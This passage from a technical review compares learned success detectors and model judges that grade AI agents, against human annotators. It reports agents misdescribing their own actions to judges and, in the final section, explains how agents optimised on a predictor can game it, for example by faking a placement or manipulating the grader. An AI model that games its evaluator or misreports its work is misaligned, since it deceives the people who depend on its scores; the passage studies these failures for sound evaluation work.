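Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a bespoke detector that DeepMind had built for the suite. This detector estimates the probability of success from 32 frames spanning the whole trajectory, the instruction, and anything the agent typed. It was also trained to tell whether an instruction belonged to the video or to a different one. A second bespoke design, which judged frame by frame, did much worse in the two tests for which the paper reports its results (71.7% and 70.4%).

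### New agents and new tasks

The table gives balanced accuracy for each trajectory as a whole.

| Test | Agents | Tasks | Bespoke detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen episodes | Same as in training | Same as in training | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Unseen behaviour | New | Same as in training | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Unseen tasks | New | New | 49.9% | 59.3% |

People reach about 88%, because annotators disagree with each other. Flamingo without fine-tuning scored 50% on all three tests, the same as guessing.

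The unseen tasks are ordinary ones that an annotator could judge without extra training. In one, the agent must arrange four pointy objects in a square, while the training tasks had only arcs and triangles. In another, it must push a train engine with a water bird, and neither object appears in the training instructions. In a third, it must hit a candle with a pillow, and the new word is "hit".

The second test supports the weak reading of the 2022 proposal, in which a model grades new agents on old scenarios. Both detectors came within about three points of human accuracy. They did slightly better on new agents than on the agents in their training data, perhaps because the new agents' outcomes were easier to judge. The test also supports slightly more than the weak reading requires, since the known tasks include rephrased instructions.

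This is a large improvement on the network in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, which scored only 62% on that team's best agent. The bespoke detector has much the same design as the 2020 network: 32 frames, an image network, a 16-layer transformer and an extra objective for matching instructions to videos. The training data differed more. The 2020 network was trained only on recordings of people, which stopped soon after they succeeded. Agents' recordings ran for a fixed time, so success tended to come earlier in them. Adding labelled trajectories from earlier agents probably accounts for much of the improvement, although the agents and the amount of data also changed.

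The third test is evidence against the strong reading, in which a model also grades scenarios that no person has annotated. The bespoke detector performed at chance, and Flamingo closed only about a quarter of the gap between chance and human accuracy. Neither model had lost accuracy when only the agents were new, so the new tasks almost certainly caused the drop. As of 2023, then, a team that replaced the suite's scenarios would have needed human annotators again.

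### What the accuracy figures leave out

Du and colleagues pooled the new agents' results into one balanced accuracy for each test and did not rank the agents by their detectors' verdicts. The paper therefore does not show whether error rates differed from agent to agent. If the rates did differ, a detector with 85% balanced accuracy overall could still rank two good agents in the wrong order, as with agents A and B in the previous section.

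No one in these tests trained a Playhouse agent to satisfy the detector, so the new agents were under no particular pressure to produce behaviour that looks successful to a model but not to a person. The researchers also did not build a second version of the suite, retrain the detector and compare it with interactive evaluation, so they did not complete one round of the proposed cycle.

Questions that the agent must answer in words are missing too. The evidence on grading such answers comes from an early model in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*. It ranked the agents almost correctly, but it was much less accurate on individual episodes than it was for movement tasks, and it overestimated success rates. The team suspected that the human recordings used to train the model contained too few wrong answers.

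### A moved camera and unfamiliar videos

A renewed benchmark may also look different. Du and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm that inserts gears into a basket or removes them. The three gear sizes made six tasks, with 101,789 human-operated demonstrations. The robotics team's custom detector used a separate image classifier for each task, while a single fine-tuned Flamingo model covered all six.

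With the original camera, the bespoke detectors were more accurate than Flamingo, with balanced accuracy of 97% to 99% against 82% to 96%. The test set inflates these figures because it contained all the training episodes plus 2,076 new ones. When the researchers switched to a camera on the other side of the basket, the bespoke detectors fell to between 51% and 54% on three of the six tasks, close to guessing. Flamingo lost between 4.6 and 7.8 points and was now better on five tasks. When the researchers instead added pegs and a board to the basket as distractions, Flamingo lost at most 4.5 points and the bespoke detectors lost up to 27.4.

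A more accurate detector did not clearly lead to a more successful robot. The researchers used each detector to pick out successful demonstrations of inserting the large gear, then trained a robot to imitate them. The robot succeeded in 30% of 100 attempts when trained on Flamingo's selection and 33% when trained on the bespoke detector's, a difference well within chance.

Flamingo did not handle every visual change well. The researchers also fine-tuned it on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of everyday activities such as washing dishes and gardening. The model had to distinguish clips in which an action reached its decisive moment from clips taken just before that moment. Its balanced accuracy was 99% on the training videos and 62% on held-out ones. Each new video shows a different place, different objects and often a different activity, so this test is closer to regenerating an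 entire benchmark than to moving a camera.

### Newer detectors on new tasks

These results are dated, because the models that researchers start from have improved a great deal since Flamingo. Much of the recent work on success detectors is in robotics, where a detector can supply the reward for training as well as the score.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes one of the newest, a 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,598 recorded attempts at tasks, mostly by robots. It receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera, and outputs a probability of success. Chen tested it on new recordings of the SO-101, a robot arm that was in the training data, but excluded two of the arm's eight tasks, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg, from the robot training data. Chen also tested it on recordings from laboratories, robots or camera set-ups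 outside the robot training data. The table gives balanced accuracies.

| | Known robot, all tasks (268 attempts) | Known robot, the two withheld tasks (80 attempts) | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 92.5% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, from four frames | 92.8% | 96.3% | 79.1% |

RoboJev is 92.5% accurate on new tasks, compared with 59.3% for Flamingo. The comparison favors RoboJev, since there are only two new tasks and Chen did not also withhold the robot's control policies. Still, it suggests that a new task in a familiar setting is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

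As the second row shows, robot training raised accuracy by seven points over all the known robot's tasks, but by only about one point on the two withheld tasks. The model was already good at those before it had seen any of the robot recordings. The labels therefore mainly improved grading of the tasks they covered, while accuracy on new tasks came from the general model. In the Playhouse, by contrast, all of Flamingo's ability came from fine-tuning, because the untuned model was guessing.

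*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested its detector on new tasks across a much broader range of robots. No task description appeared in both the training and test recordings, and people verified the 2,831 test examples, which cover 14 types of robot. The detector grades progress from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The 8-billion-parameter version was off by 0.665 of a point on average, compared with 0.892 for the same model before this training and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best general model tested.

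The training clearly helped, but the detector's error varied widely around the average. On recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo, the error was 1.394 points. If a benchmark's next version contained a higher proportion of such scenes, its scores would become less reliable even though the detector's published average stayed the same.

### New laboratories and robots

RoboJev's accuracy fell to 78.2% on unfamiliar laboratories and robots, within the margin of error of its starting model's 79.4%. None of the general models in Chen's comparison reached 80% either, so the recordings may be hard to judge.

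Specialising a detector can damage its performance elsewhere. Chen limited this damage in the large model by penalising it, on some of the training data, for moving too far from its original answers. In a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version, increasing the strength of the robot training from a quarter to full raised balanced accuracy on the known robot from 84.0% to 89.1% but lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar recordings from 72.6% to 61.4%. A benchmark team that chose its detector by accuracy on the current version could easily pick the one least suited to the next version.

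Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. On the unfamiliar recordings, RoboJev still gave a random success a higher probability than a random failure 89% of the time, but its probabilities were often too low, and Chen counted only those above 50% as successes throughout. A team could use some local human marks to choose a better cut-off, though this would bring back a little annotation. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing the model, so the test was not completely blind.

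In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the problem with more varied data. They trained a detector on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, then collected 976 new ones at three universities. The new recordings covered six robots and other bodies, including a human hand, and three of the six were absent from the training data. The detector ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47.

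A detector can rank attempts reasonably well but still be poor at classifying them as successes or failures. In Chen's comparison, which used unfamiliar recordings published by the Robometer team, Robometer ranked a success above a failure 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 59.8%. Benchmarks that report success rates need accurate yes/no verdicts. The extra training does not always help, and *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found that a general model without it followed progress through successful robot episodes at least as well as Robometer did.

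### Failures missing from the training data

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a detector trained on them has few failures to learn from. RoboReward therefore adds artificial failures, for example by pairing a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put it on a shelf, or by cutting a successful video short. Without these examples, the average error of its 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points. On the part of the test set that came from real attempts by a single type of robot, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without), so testing only on that robot would not have shown their benefit.

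*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) likewise creates failures by altering successful trajectories, and reports the best results to date on three real-world benchmarks outside its training data. Real failures also help. Adding them to Robometer's training data raised its rank correlation on the new recordings from 0.54 to 0.64.

New agents may fail in ways that neither approach anticipates, and an overall accuracy figure can hide this. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a robot try to open a particular drawer. Robometer ranked successes above failures 85% of the time, but only 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to spot. As agents improve, they should produce fewer of those easy failures, and near misses may make up a larger share of the remaining failures. The detector's false positive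 rate would then rise even if the detector stayed the same.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, accepts learned judges in place of human scoring only where the outcome is visible and researchers have checked both error rates on "relevant failures". For a benchmark, those failures must include the new agent's own.

### How many marks a new version would need

If old annotations do not carry over reliably to new scenarios, the team can annotate part of each new version and retrain the detector. The effort depends on how many annotations retraining needs. Du and colleagues' training set looks discouragingly large at first, since it contains as many trajectories as the suite would generate for about 340 agents.

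Far fewer episodes may be enough for a narrow set of tasks. In a second robot-arm experiment, Du and colleagues trained on only 100 to 200 episodes per task. Flamingo reached 78%, 85% and 93% on inserting the small, medium and large gears, and the bespoke detectors still exceeded 95% on removing the medium and large ones. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a classifier for a suite of ten simulated tasks on 2,000 trajectories, or about 200 per task. The classifier judged 468 of 500 trajectories correctly and overstated the success rate by 3.2 points. Its labels came from the simulator, so they were free and consistent. The same number of labels from annotators who disagree on about one case in ten would probably be less effective.

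At 200 marks per scenario, a fresh set of 160 scenarios would need 32,000 marks, as many as the suite's full human evaluation of 20 agents. The detector would therefore only begin to save work with the twenty-first agent. If 200 marks were enough for each of the suite's 16 categories, the total would be 3,200, or two agents' worth. The Playhouse results do not show which estimate is closer. Flamingo worked on rephrased instructions but not on new objects, actions or arrangements, so the number of marks needed depends on how much the new scenarios differ from the old ones. A team could need fewer marks by changing little from version to version, but this would also renew the benchmark less.

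## How often general-purpose models agree with people about agent success

A prompted judge needs no human marks before it can grade agents, whereas a success detector needs thousands. Researchers give a general-purpose model the agent's instruction and a record of what the agent did, and ask whether the agent succeeded. If such judges agreed with people closely enough, a team could replace every scenario in a benchmark and grade agents on the new version the same day. Most of the evidence comes from agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers, where the record, or trajectory, is a sequence of screenshots and actions such as taps and typed text.

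### What the judge sees

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt of a fairly typical judge. The benchmark gives agents 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives the task, a screenshot from before each action, the actions, the final screen and the agent's answer. It also receives a rubric, a list of 4 to 13 criteria that break the task into parts. It marks each criterion as met only if there is clear evidence, then gives a verdict on the whole task. Simpler judges give a verdict without a rubric.

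A long trajectory can contain over a hundred screenshots, so evaluators have to choose which ones to give the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested several options with a plain judge based on GPT-5-mini. The judge agreed with the human label on 83.8% of trajectories when given only the final screenshot, and on 90.8% when given up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. Agreement fell to 86.7% with 192 smaller screenshots that had the same total number of pixels. Choosing frames around informative actions, such as switching apps, did no better than even spacing.

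Grading the screenshots one at a time is riskier. Jang and colleagues tried a judge that evaluates each step separately and counts a criterion as met if any step appears to satisfy it. Its kappa with people was 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the judge given the whole trajectory, and it wrongly marked 188 criteria as met instead of 79. This rule, which is similar to Flamingo's any-clip rule, made the grader more lenient, at least on the iPhone tasks.

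### Lenient judges and strict checkers

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories by agents built on four models, covering 351 tasks from five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers labelled the trajectories. A second annotator relabelled one agent's trajectories on one benchmark and agreed with the first annotator about success 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues mainly compared judges by precision, the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that people confirm. The best of the 12 judges, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final web page, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes.

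That precision makes the judge look less accurate than it is, because the agents usually failed. People marked only 356 of the 1,302 trajectories (27%) as successes. At that success rate, the judge's two figures imply a false positive rate of about 14% and a balanced accuracy of about 85%, similar to Flamingo's on familiar tasks in the Playhouse. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 90% for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. Precision, like plain accuracy, can therefore rise just because the agents got better.

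The five benchmarks also have official checkers, programs that test the outcome against fixed rules. Their precision, 83.8%, was higher than any judge's, but they recognised only 55.9% of the real successes. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the checker rejected this because it accepted only the park's name. The scripted probe tasks in the Playhouse were brittle in the same way.

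The table gives success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent's model | People | GPT-4o judge | Official checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's success rate, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-VL and by 5 to 9 points for the others. As a result, it ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although human ratings put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The checker also reversed the two agents. There were fewer than 100 tasks, so the judge's reversal depends on only a couple of trajectories, but the extra ten points or so it gave Qwen2.5-VL are harder to attribute to chance. Bias towards the judge's own model can't explain the reversal, since that model, GPT-4o, was the one ranked too low.

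Judges often accepted an agent's account of what it had done. One task asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another task asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon on the box. The agent found the cereal and put it in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge credited it with the purchase. If some models misdescribe their own actions more often than others, this kind of judge will overrate them more.

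### One judge's error rates, agent by agent

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge that ignores the agent's final answer and relies on screenshots and the list of actions. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the key points of the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots above a threshold are kept.
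3. The model reads the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the actions, and decides between success and failure.

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Six agents attempted every task. At least two people labelled each trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time. Two older judges using the same model agreed with them about 79% of the time.

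Xue and colleagues also report each agent's success rate according to people (p) and according to WebJudge (q), along with the share of trajectories on which the two agree (A). These three figures are enough to calculate WebJudge's error rates for each agent, because the share of trajectories that people and WebJudge both call successes is (A + p + q − 1) / 2.

| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement | True positive rate | False positive rate |
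|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 75% | 10% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 74% | 9% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 76% | 10% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 84% | 17% |

WebJudge's error rates differ between agents. It accepted 5% of Browser Use's failures and 17% of Operator's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with 300 tasks per agent. Operator also had the highest true positive rate. It was 5 points ahead of Claude Computer Use 3.7 by human labels and 11 points ahead by WebJudge's labels. If WebJudge had made errors at the same rates on both agents, the gap would have shrunk to three or four points. The unequal errors happened to favour the better agent here, so the two kept their order.

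WebJudge's results on other data are mixed. On the AgentRewardBench trajectories, its precision was 82.0%, far above the earlier best of 69.8%. But it rejected so many real successes that its estimates of agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 8.1 for the less precise GPT-4o judge. On phone trajectories, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports an accuracy of 87.6% for WebJudge with GPT-5-mini. A Microsoft team measured much lower figures, 72% and 64%, when it compared WebJudge with its own judge.

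### The Universal Verifier

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe the Microsoft judge, which they call the Universal Verifier. It consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. One of their examples is the task of finding the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buying it on Amazon. The verifier grades it as follows:

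1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did. Here the criteria are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent may go without the user's permission.
2. The model scores the rubric using only the agent's actions and written claims.
3. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each.
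4. It scores the rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence. In the example, the agent lost a point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
5. It checks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the cart.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The rubric score measures how well the agent worked, and the final decision records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login page gets full marks on the rubric and still fails the task.

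Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements that weren't in the task. For example, one task was to find a concert in Nashville and songs by its performers, but the old rubric also required ticket information and web links. The agent scored 5 out of 9 under that rubric and failed, but scored 5 out of 6 under the improved one and passed. The verifier needs many model calls, with 65 for a typical trajectory of 47 screenshots.

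The team tested the verifier on trajectories from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. Annotators managed by Browserbase, an outside company, labelled another 106 from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark for which Xue and colleagues had designed WebJudge.

| Labels and judge | Accuracy | Kappa | False positive rate | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, Universal Verifier | 81% | 0.64 | 1% | 32% |
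| In-house, WebJudge | 72% | 0.44 | 22% | 33% |
| Outside, Universal Verifier | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |
| Outside, WebJudge | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failure, but it misses almost a third of successes. Some of this strictness comes from its underlying model, GPT-5.2. When WebJudge was run with the same model, its false positive rate on the in-house set fell from 22% to 7%, but the share of successes it missed rose from 33% to 57%. With GPT-5.1 scoring the same rubrics, the Universal Verifier missed 14% of successes and accepted 12% of failures, and its kappa was slightly higher than with GPT-5.2.

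Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They compare its kappa of 0.58 on the outside set with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. The outside annotators graded each trajectory blind, then read the verifier's verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. The 0.58 uses these second answers, which were not independent of the verifier. On the blind labels, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the two annotators. The in-house figure of 0.64 has a different weakness, since the team had developed the verifier on the same 140 trajectories.

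Reading the verifier's reasons led annotators to change 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. The published accuracy and error rates imply that annotators put Fara-7B's success rate at about 28% before reading the reasons and about 16% afterwards. The later labels also count against WebJudge, because any trajectory it accepted became a false positive if annotators changed their verdict to failure.

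An agent's published score can depend heavily on the judge. On WebVoyager, a popular web benchmark, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier on the same tasks. The same change of judge lowered the score of an agent based on GPT-5 from 90.6% to 71.0%, so the gap between the two agents grew from 16 points to 33.

The verifier misses so many successes that the lower scores may be too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using the error rates in the table, would put Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager at 49% to 55%, roughly midway between the two published scores. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from other benchmarks.

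The team also tested whether an AI agent could build a verifier by itself. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the general design principles and the code, but removed all the prompts. They told it to raise kappa against the in-house labels without raising the false positive rate. After about a day, it levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55, whereas the human expert had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. When it started from the expert's finished prompts, it found further improvements. Some of these may be noise, because repeated runs with identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. Either way, the agent depended on 140 fixed human labels to tell whether a change had helped, so people still had to define what a good grader was.

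### Different people, models and agents

A judge's agreement with people can vary considerably from one annotator to another. Jang and colleagues had four people label 128 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.6 and compared their labels with those of the GPT-5.4 Mini judge. The overall kappa was 0.77. For individual annotators it ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, but each person graded a different set of only 26 to 47 trajectories, so some of the spread is probably due to chance.

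Regrading the same 128 trajectories with other models gave kappas from 0.51 to 0.79 with the human labels. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people most, and GPT-5.4, a larger model from the same family as the original judge, agreed least. GPT-5.4 rejected 27 trajectories that people had accepted and accepted only one that they had rejected. A more capable model won't necessarily be a better judge under the same prompt.

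The original judge also agreed less with annotators on other agents' trajectories. Its kappa was 0.60 on 32 trajectories by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 by Gemini 3 Flash. These samples are small, and the annotators had less calibration than for the original set. Still, the benchmark scores six agents, and the kappa of 0.77 that the paper reports as its validation comes from only one agent's trajectories.

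Jang and colleagues found no sign that judges favour their own model family. Gemini 3 Flash rated GPT agents successful slightly more often than the GPT judge did.

### Thirty judges on phones

The largest comparison of judges is in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Its dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 trajectories by four agents on 289 tasks from six phone benchmarks. Two to four people labelled each trajectory and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

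The plain judge with evenly spaced screenshots, running on Gemini 3 Flash, was the most accurate. In 25 comparisons between the plain judge and a more elaborate, purpose-built method using the same model, the plain judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. WebJudge used 20 times as much text and image input as the plain judge and was 3 points less accurate.

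To see how judges rank agents, the researchers treated each of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark as a separate entry. Some judges moved an entry by as many as 13 places. The best judge's success rates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those from human labels.

That correlation is easier to achieve than it looks because the 24 entries had human-judged success rates ranging from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread came from differences between the benchmarks. Each entry also had only 19 to 67 trajectories. The best judge's estimates were still off by 6.4 points on average, more than the difference between many pairs of competing agents.

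Across the 30 judges in the study, a judge's balanced accuracy predicted how well it ranked agents, with a correlation of 0.87, but its precision did not, with a correlation of zero. A judge can achieve high precision by rejecting every doubtful case, but it then misses real successes, possibly more for some agents than for others. The researchers suggest that precision may matter more when a judge's verdicts are used as rewards in training.

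Models also make different mistakes. The researchers looked at trajectories that at least four of five methods had misjudged.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories misjudged by at least four methods | 48 | 78 |
| Real successes rejected | 30 | 7 |
| Real failures accepted | 18 | 71 |
| Most common causes | Relied too much on the last screenshot | Overlooked a condition in the task, or accepted partial completion |

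Only 22 trajectories appeared in both groups. Switching between the models would therefore change which agents benefit, even if the two judges had similar overall accuracy. An agent that often stops halfway would score higher under Qwen, while one that completes the task and then returns to the home screen might score higher under a judge that relies less on the final image.

Combining judges gives a team some control over the balance between precision and recall. With GPT-5-mini, accepting a trajectory when at least three of the six methods accepted it gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

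The researchers chose the best of the 30 judges on five of the phone benchmarks and applied it to the sixth. On average, it was only 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge for that benchmark. This is encouraging for benchmarks that change their tasks, because prompted judges seem to handle new tasks much better than the 2023 detectors did in the Playhouse. However, the same four agents appeared in all six benchmarks, so this did not test the judges on new agents.

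### Grading individual steps

A success rate does not show where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 long desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For every step of an agent's trajectory, human annotators recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

The table compares people with the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which balances precision and recall and weights "yes" and "no" labels equally. The last column gives the agreement (kappa) between two people labelling independently.

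| Question about each step | People | Judge | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 0.99 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 0.85 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 0.87 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.94 |

The judge was almost as accurate as people at identifying whether the agent had eventually completed a subgoal (94.1% compared with 95.6%), which is what a success rate depends on. It was much less accurate than people at judging feasibility and progress. People also disagreed more about these questions, but not nearly enough to account for the difference.

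GPT-5.6 Sol judged subgoals infeasible less often than people did, and more reasoning widened the gap. People called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the model with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. A team that used this judge to find broken tasks in a new version of a benchmark would miss many of them and might blame the agents for the resulting failures.

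Collecting the human labels took more than 5,000 hours, while running the best judge on all 305 tasks cost about $250. Some models may be harder to use this way, because Wang and colleagues sent each trajectory in a single request of up to 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of that size.

### What it means to be as good as people

The best judge on MobileJudgeBench agreed 90.9% of the time with final labels that several people had settled on. Two individual people, either of whom may be wrong, agreed with each other 88.4% of the time. Because the judge and the individuals were compared with different things, these figures don't show that the judge is better than a person.

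The rate at which two annotators agree can be converted into an accuracy for each, which is comparable to the rate at which a judge matches the final label. If each annotator is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 88.4% then means that each is right about 94% of the time. By this estimate, an average annotator would match a correct final label three points more often than the best judge does. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their true accuracy is lower, but so is the quality of the final label. The alternative annotator test avoids this mismatch between the two kinds of agreement.

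Human agreement also depends on which agent is being graded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students judged whether desktop agents had fully completed their tasks. They agreed on 98.6% of one agent's trajectories (kappa 0.86) and 89.2% of another's (kappa 0.77). A model judge that agrees with people 90% of the time could therefore be close to the human level on the second agent but well below it on the first.

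Agreement also depends on what the judges are asked. *EVIDENT* (2026) had people and three model judges decide whether an agent had completed its task and whether it had adequate evidence for what it reported. The judges matched the human labels in 88% to 92% of cases overall. They rarely disagreed with people about whether the task was complete, and most disagreements were about the evidence.

Disagreement among human annotators limits how closely a judge can match their labels, but a judge may be right when the people are wrong. A Browserbase annotator gave several examples from the Universal Verifier study. In one, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met a list of conditions. It set all the filters correctly but picked the wrong car, even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. The annotator had trusted the careful procedure and missed the mistake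 until the verifier flagged it. The verifier's correct verdict would have counted as an error when compared with the blind label.

It is hard to know how many of the 34 changed verdicts were like this. People may also defer to a detailed explanation, particularly when the case is borderline. Annotators in the study never read equally detailed reasons for the opposite verdict, so we can't tell whether they were corrected or just persuaded. It would be fairer to give new annotators the disputed trajectories and the arguments for both verdicts, without saying which came from a model. That would take more human time, but only on the disputed cases.

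Two teams can also disagree because they define success differently. An expert on the Microsoft team reviewed 30 random trajectories that the AgentRewardBench annotators had marked as successes, and rejected 8 of them. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Some of the rejections probably corrected annotators' mistakes. In Rosset and colleagues' example, the task was to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. Other rejections may reflect the Microsoft team's guidelines, under which an agent may round $5.95 to $6 but fails if it adds an unrequested warranty to a purchase. The expert reviewed only trajectories marked as successes, so the check could not reveal any marked as failures that the Microsoft team would have accepted.

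If the Microsoft expert rejected the same share of the successes that the best AgentRewardBench judge had correctly identified, that judge's precision would fall from 70% to about 51%, even though neither the judge nor the agents had changed.

Some definitions of success change a score more than any of these judges do. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave phone agents deliberately incomplete requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. Their rubrics separate carrying out the required operations from making the choices the user would want. Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria about operations but fully succeeded on only 47.7% of tasks, largely because it got the user's preferences wrong. Ning and colleagues gave the judge the intended answer for every missing detail. This leaves the judge much less to interpret, but somebody must first decide what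 the user wanted in each new task.

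## What happens when agents are trained or selected on predicted success

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from agents that nobody had trained or selected to score well with the grader. Once a team uses predicted success to decide which agents to keep or which behaviour to reward, the agents change in whatever way raises the prediction. The predictor's accuracy on earlier agents is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

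Even a rare error by the predictor can matter. Suppose that in one failure out of a thousand, a robot holds an object in front of a shelf so that it looks like it is on the shelf, and the predictor accepts every such case. This adds a tenth of a percentage point to the false positive rate, too little for any of the tests described so far to detect. But an agent that learned to hold the object there every time would score 100% without ever completing the task.

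Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In machine learning, overoptimisation means pushing so hard on a learned measure that real performance gets worse. Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant, which carries over to success predictors:

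- Regressional: an agent's score is partly luck or error, so the top scorer is usually less good than it looks.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to behaviour unlike anything in the predictor's training data, where its verdicts may no longer track success.
- Causal: the predictor relies on something that accompanies success without producing it. If successful robots tend to stand still at the end, an agent could learn to stand still.
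- Adversarial: the agent actively manipulates the grader.

### Choosing the best of 500 agents

Selection alone can produce the regressional effect, even without training. DeepMind's team ran more than 500 agents through the Standardised Test Suite. If 500 agents all succeed half the time and each gets 1,600 independent marks, the standard error of each score is 1.25 points. The highest of 500 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring agent should score almost 4 points above its true rate. At the suite's worst-case standard error of about 4 points, this gap would be about 12 points.

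This happens with human marks too. The real agents differed in quality, and many were probably variants of one another. Both facts leave less room for luck. A team can also remove the luck by retesting the winner on fresh continuations.

Fresh continuations do not help if the predictor is systematically lenient towards the winner. For independent, normally distributed quality and error, the formula in Gao and colleagues implies that the real part of an agent's lead over the average is, in expectation, the fraction

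Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

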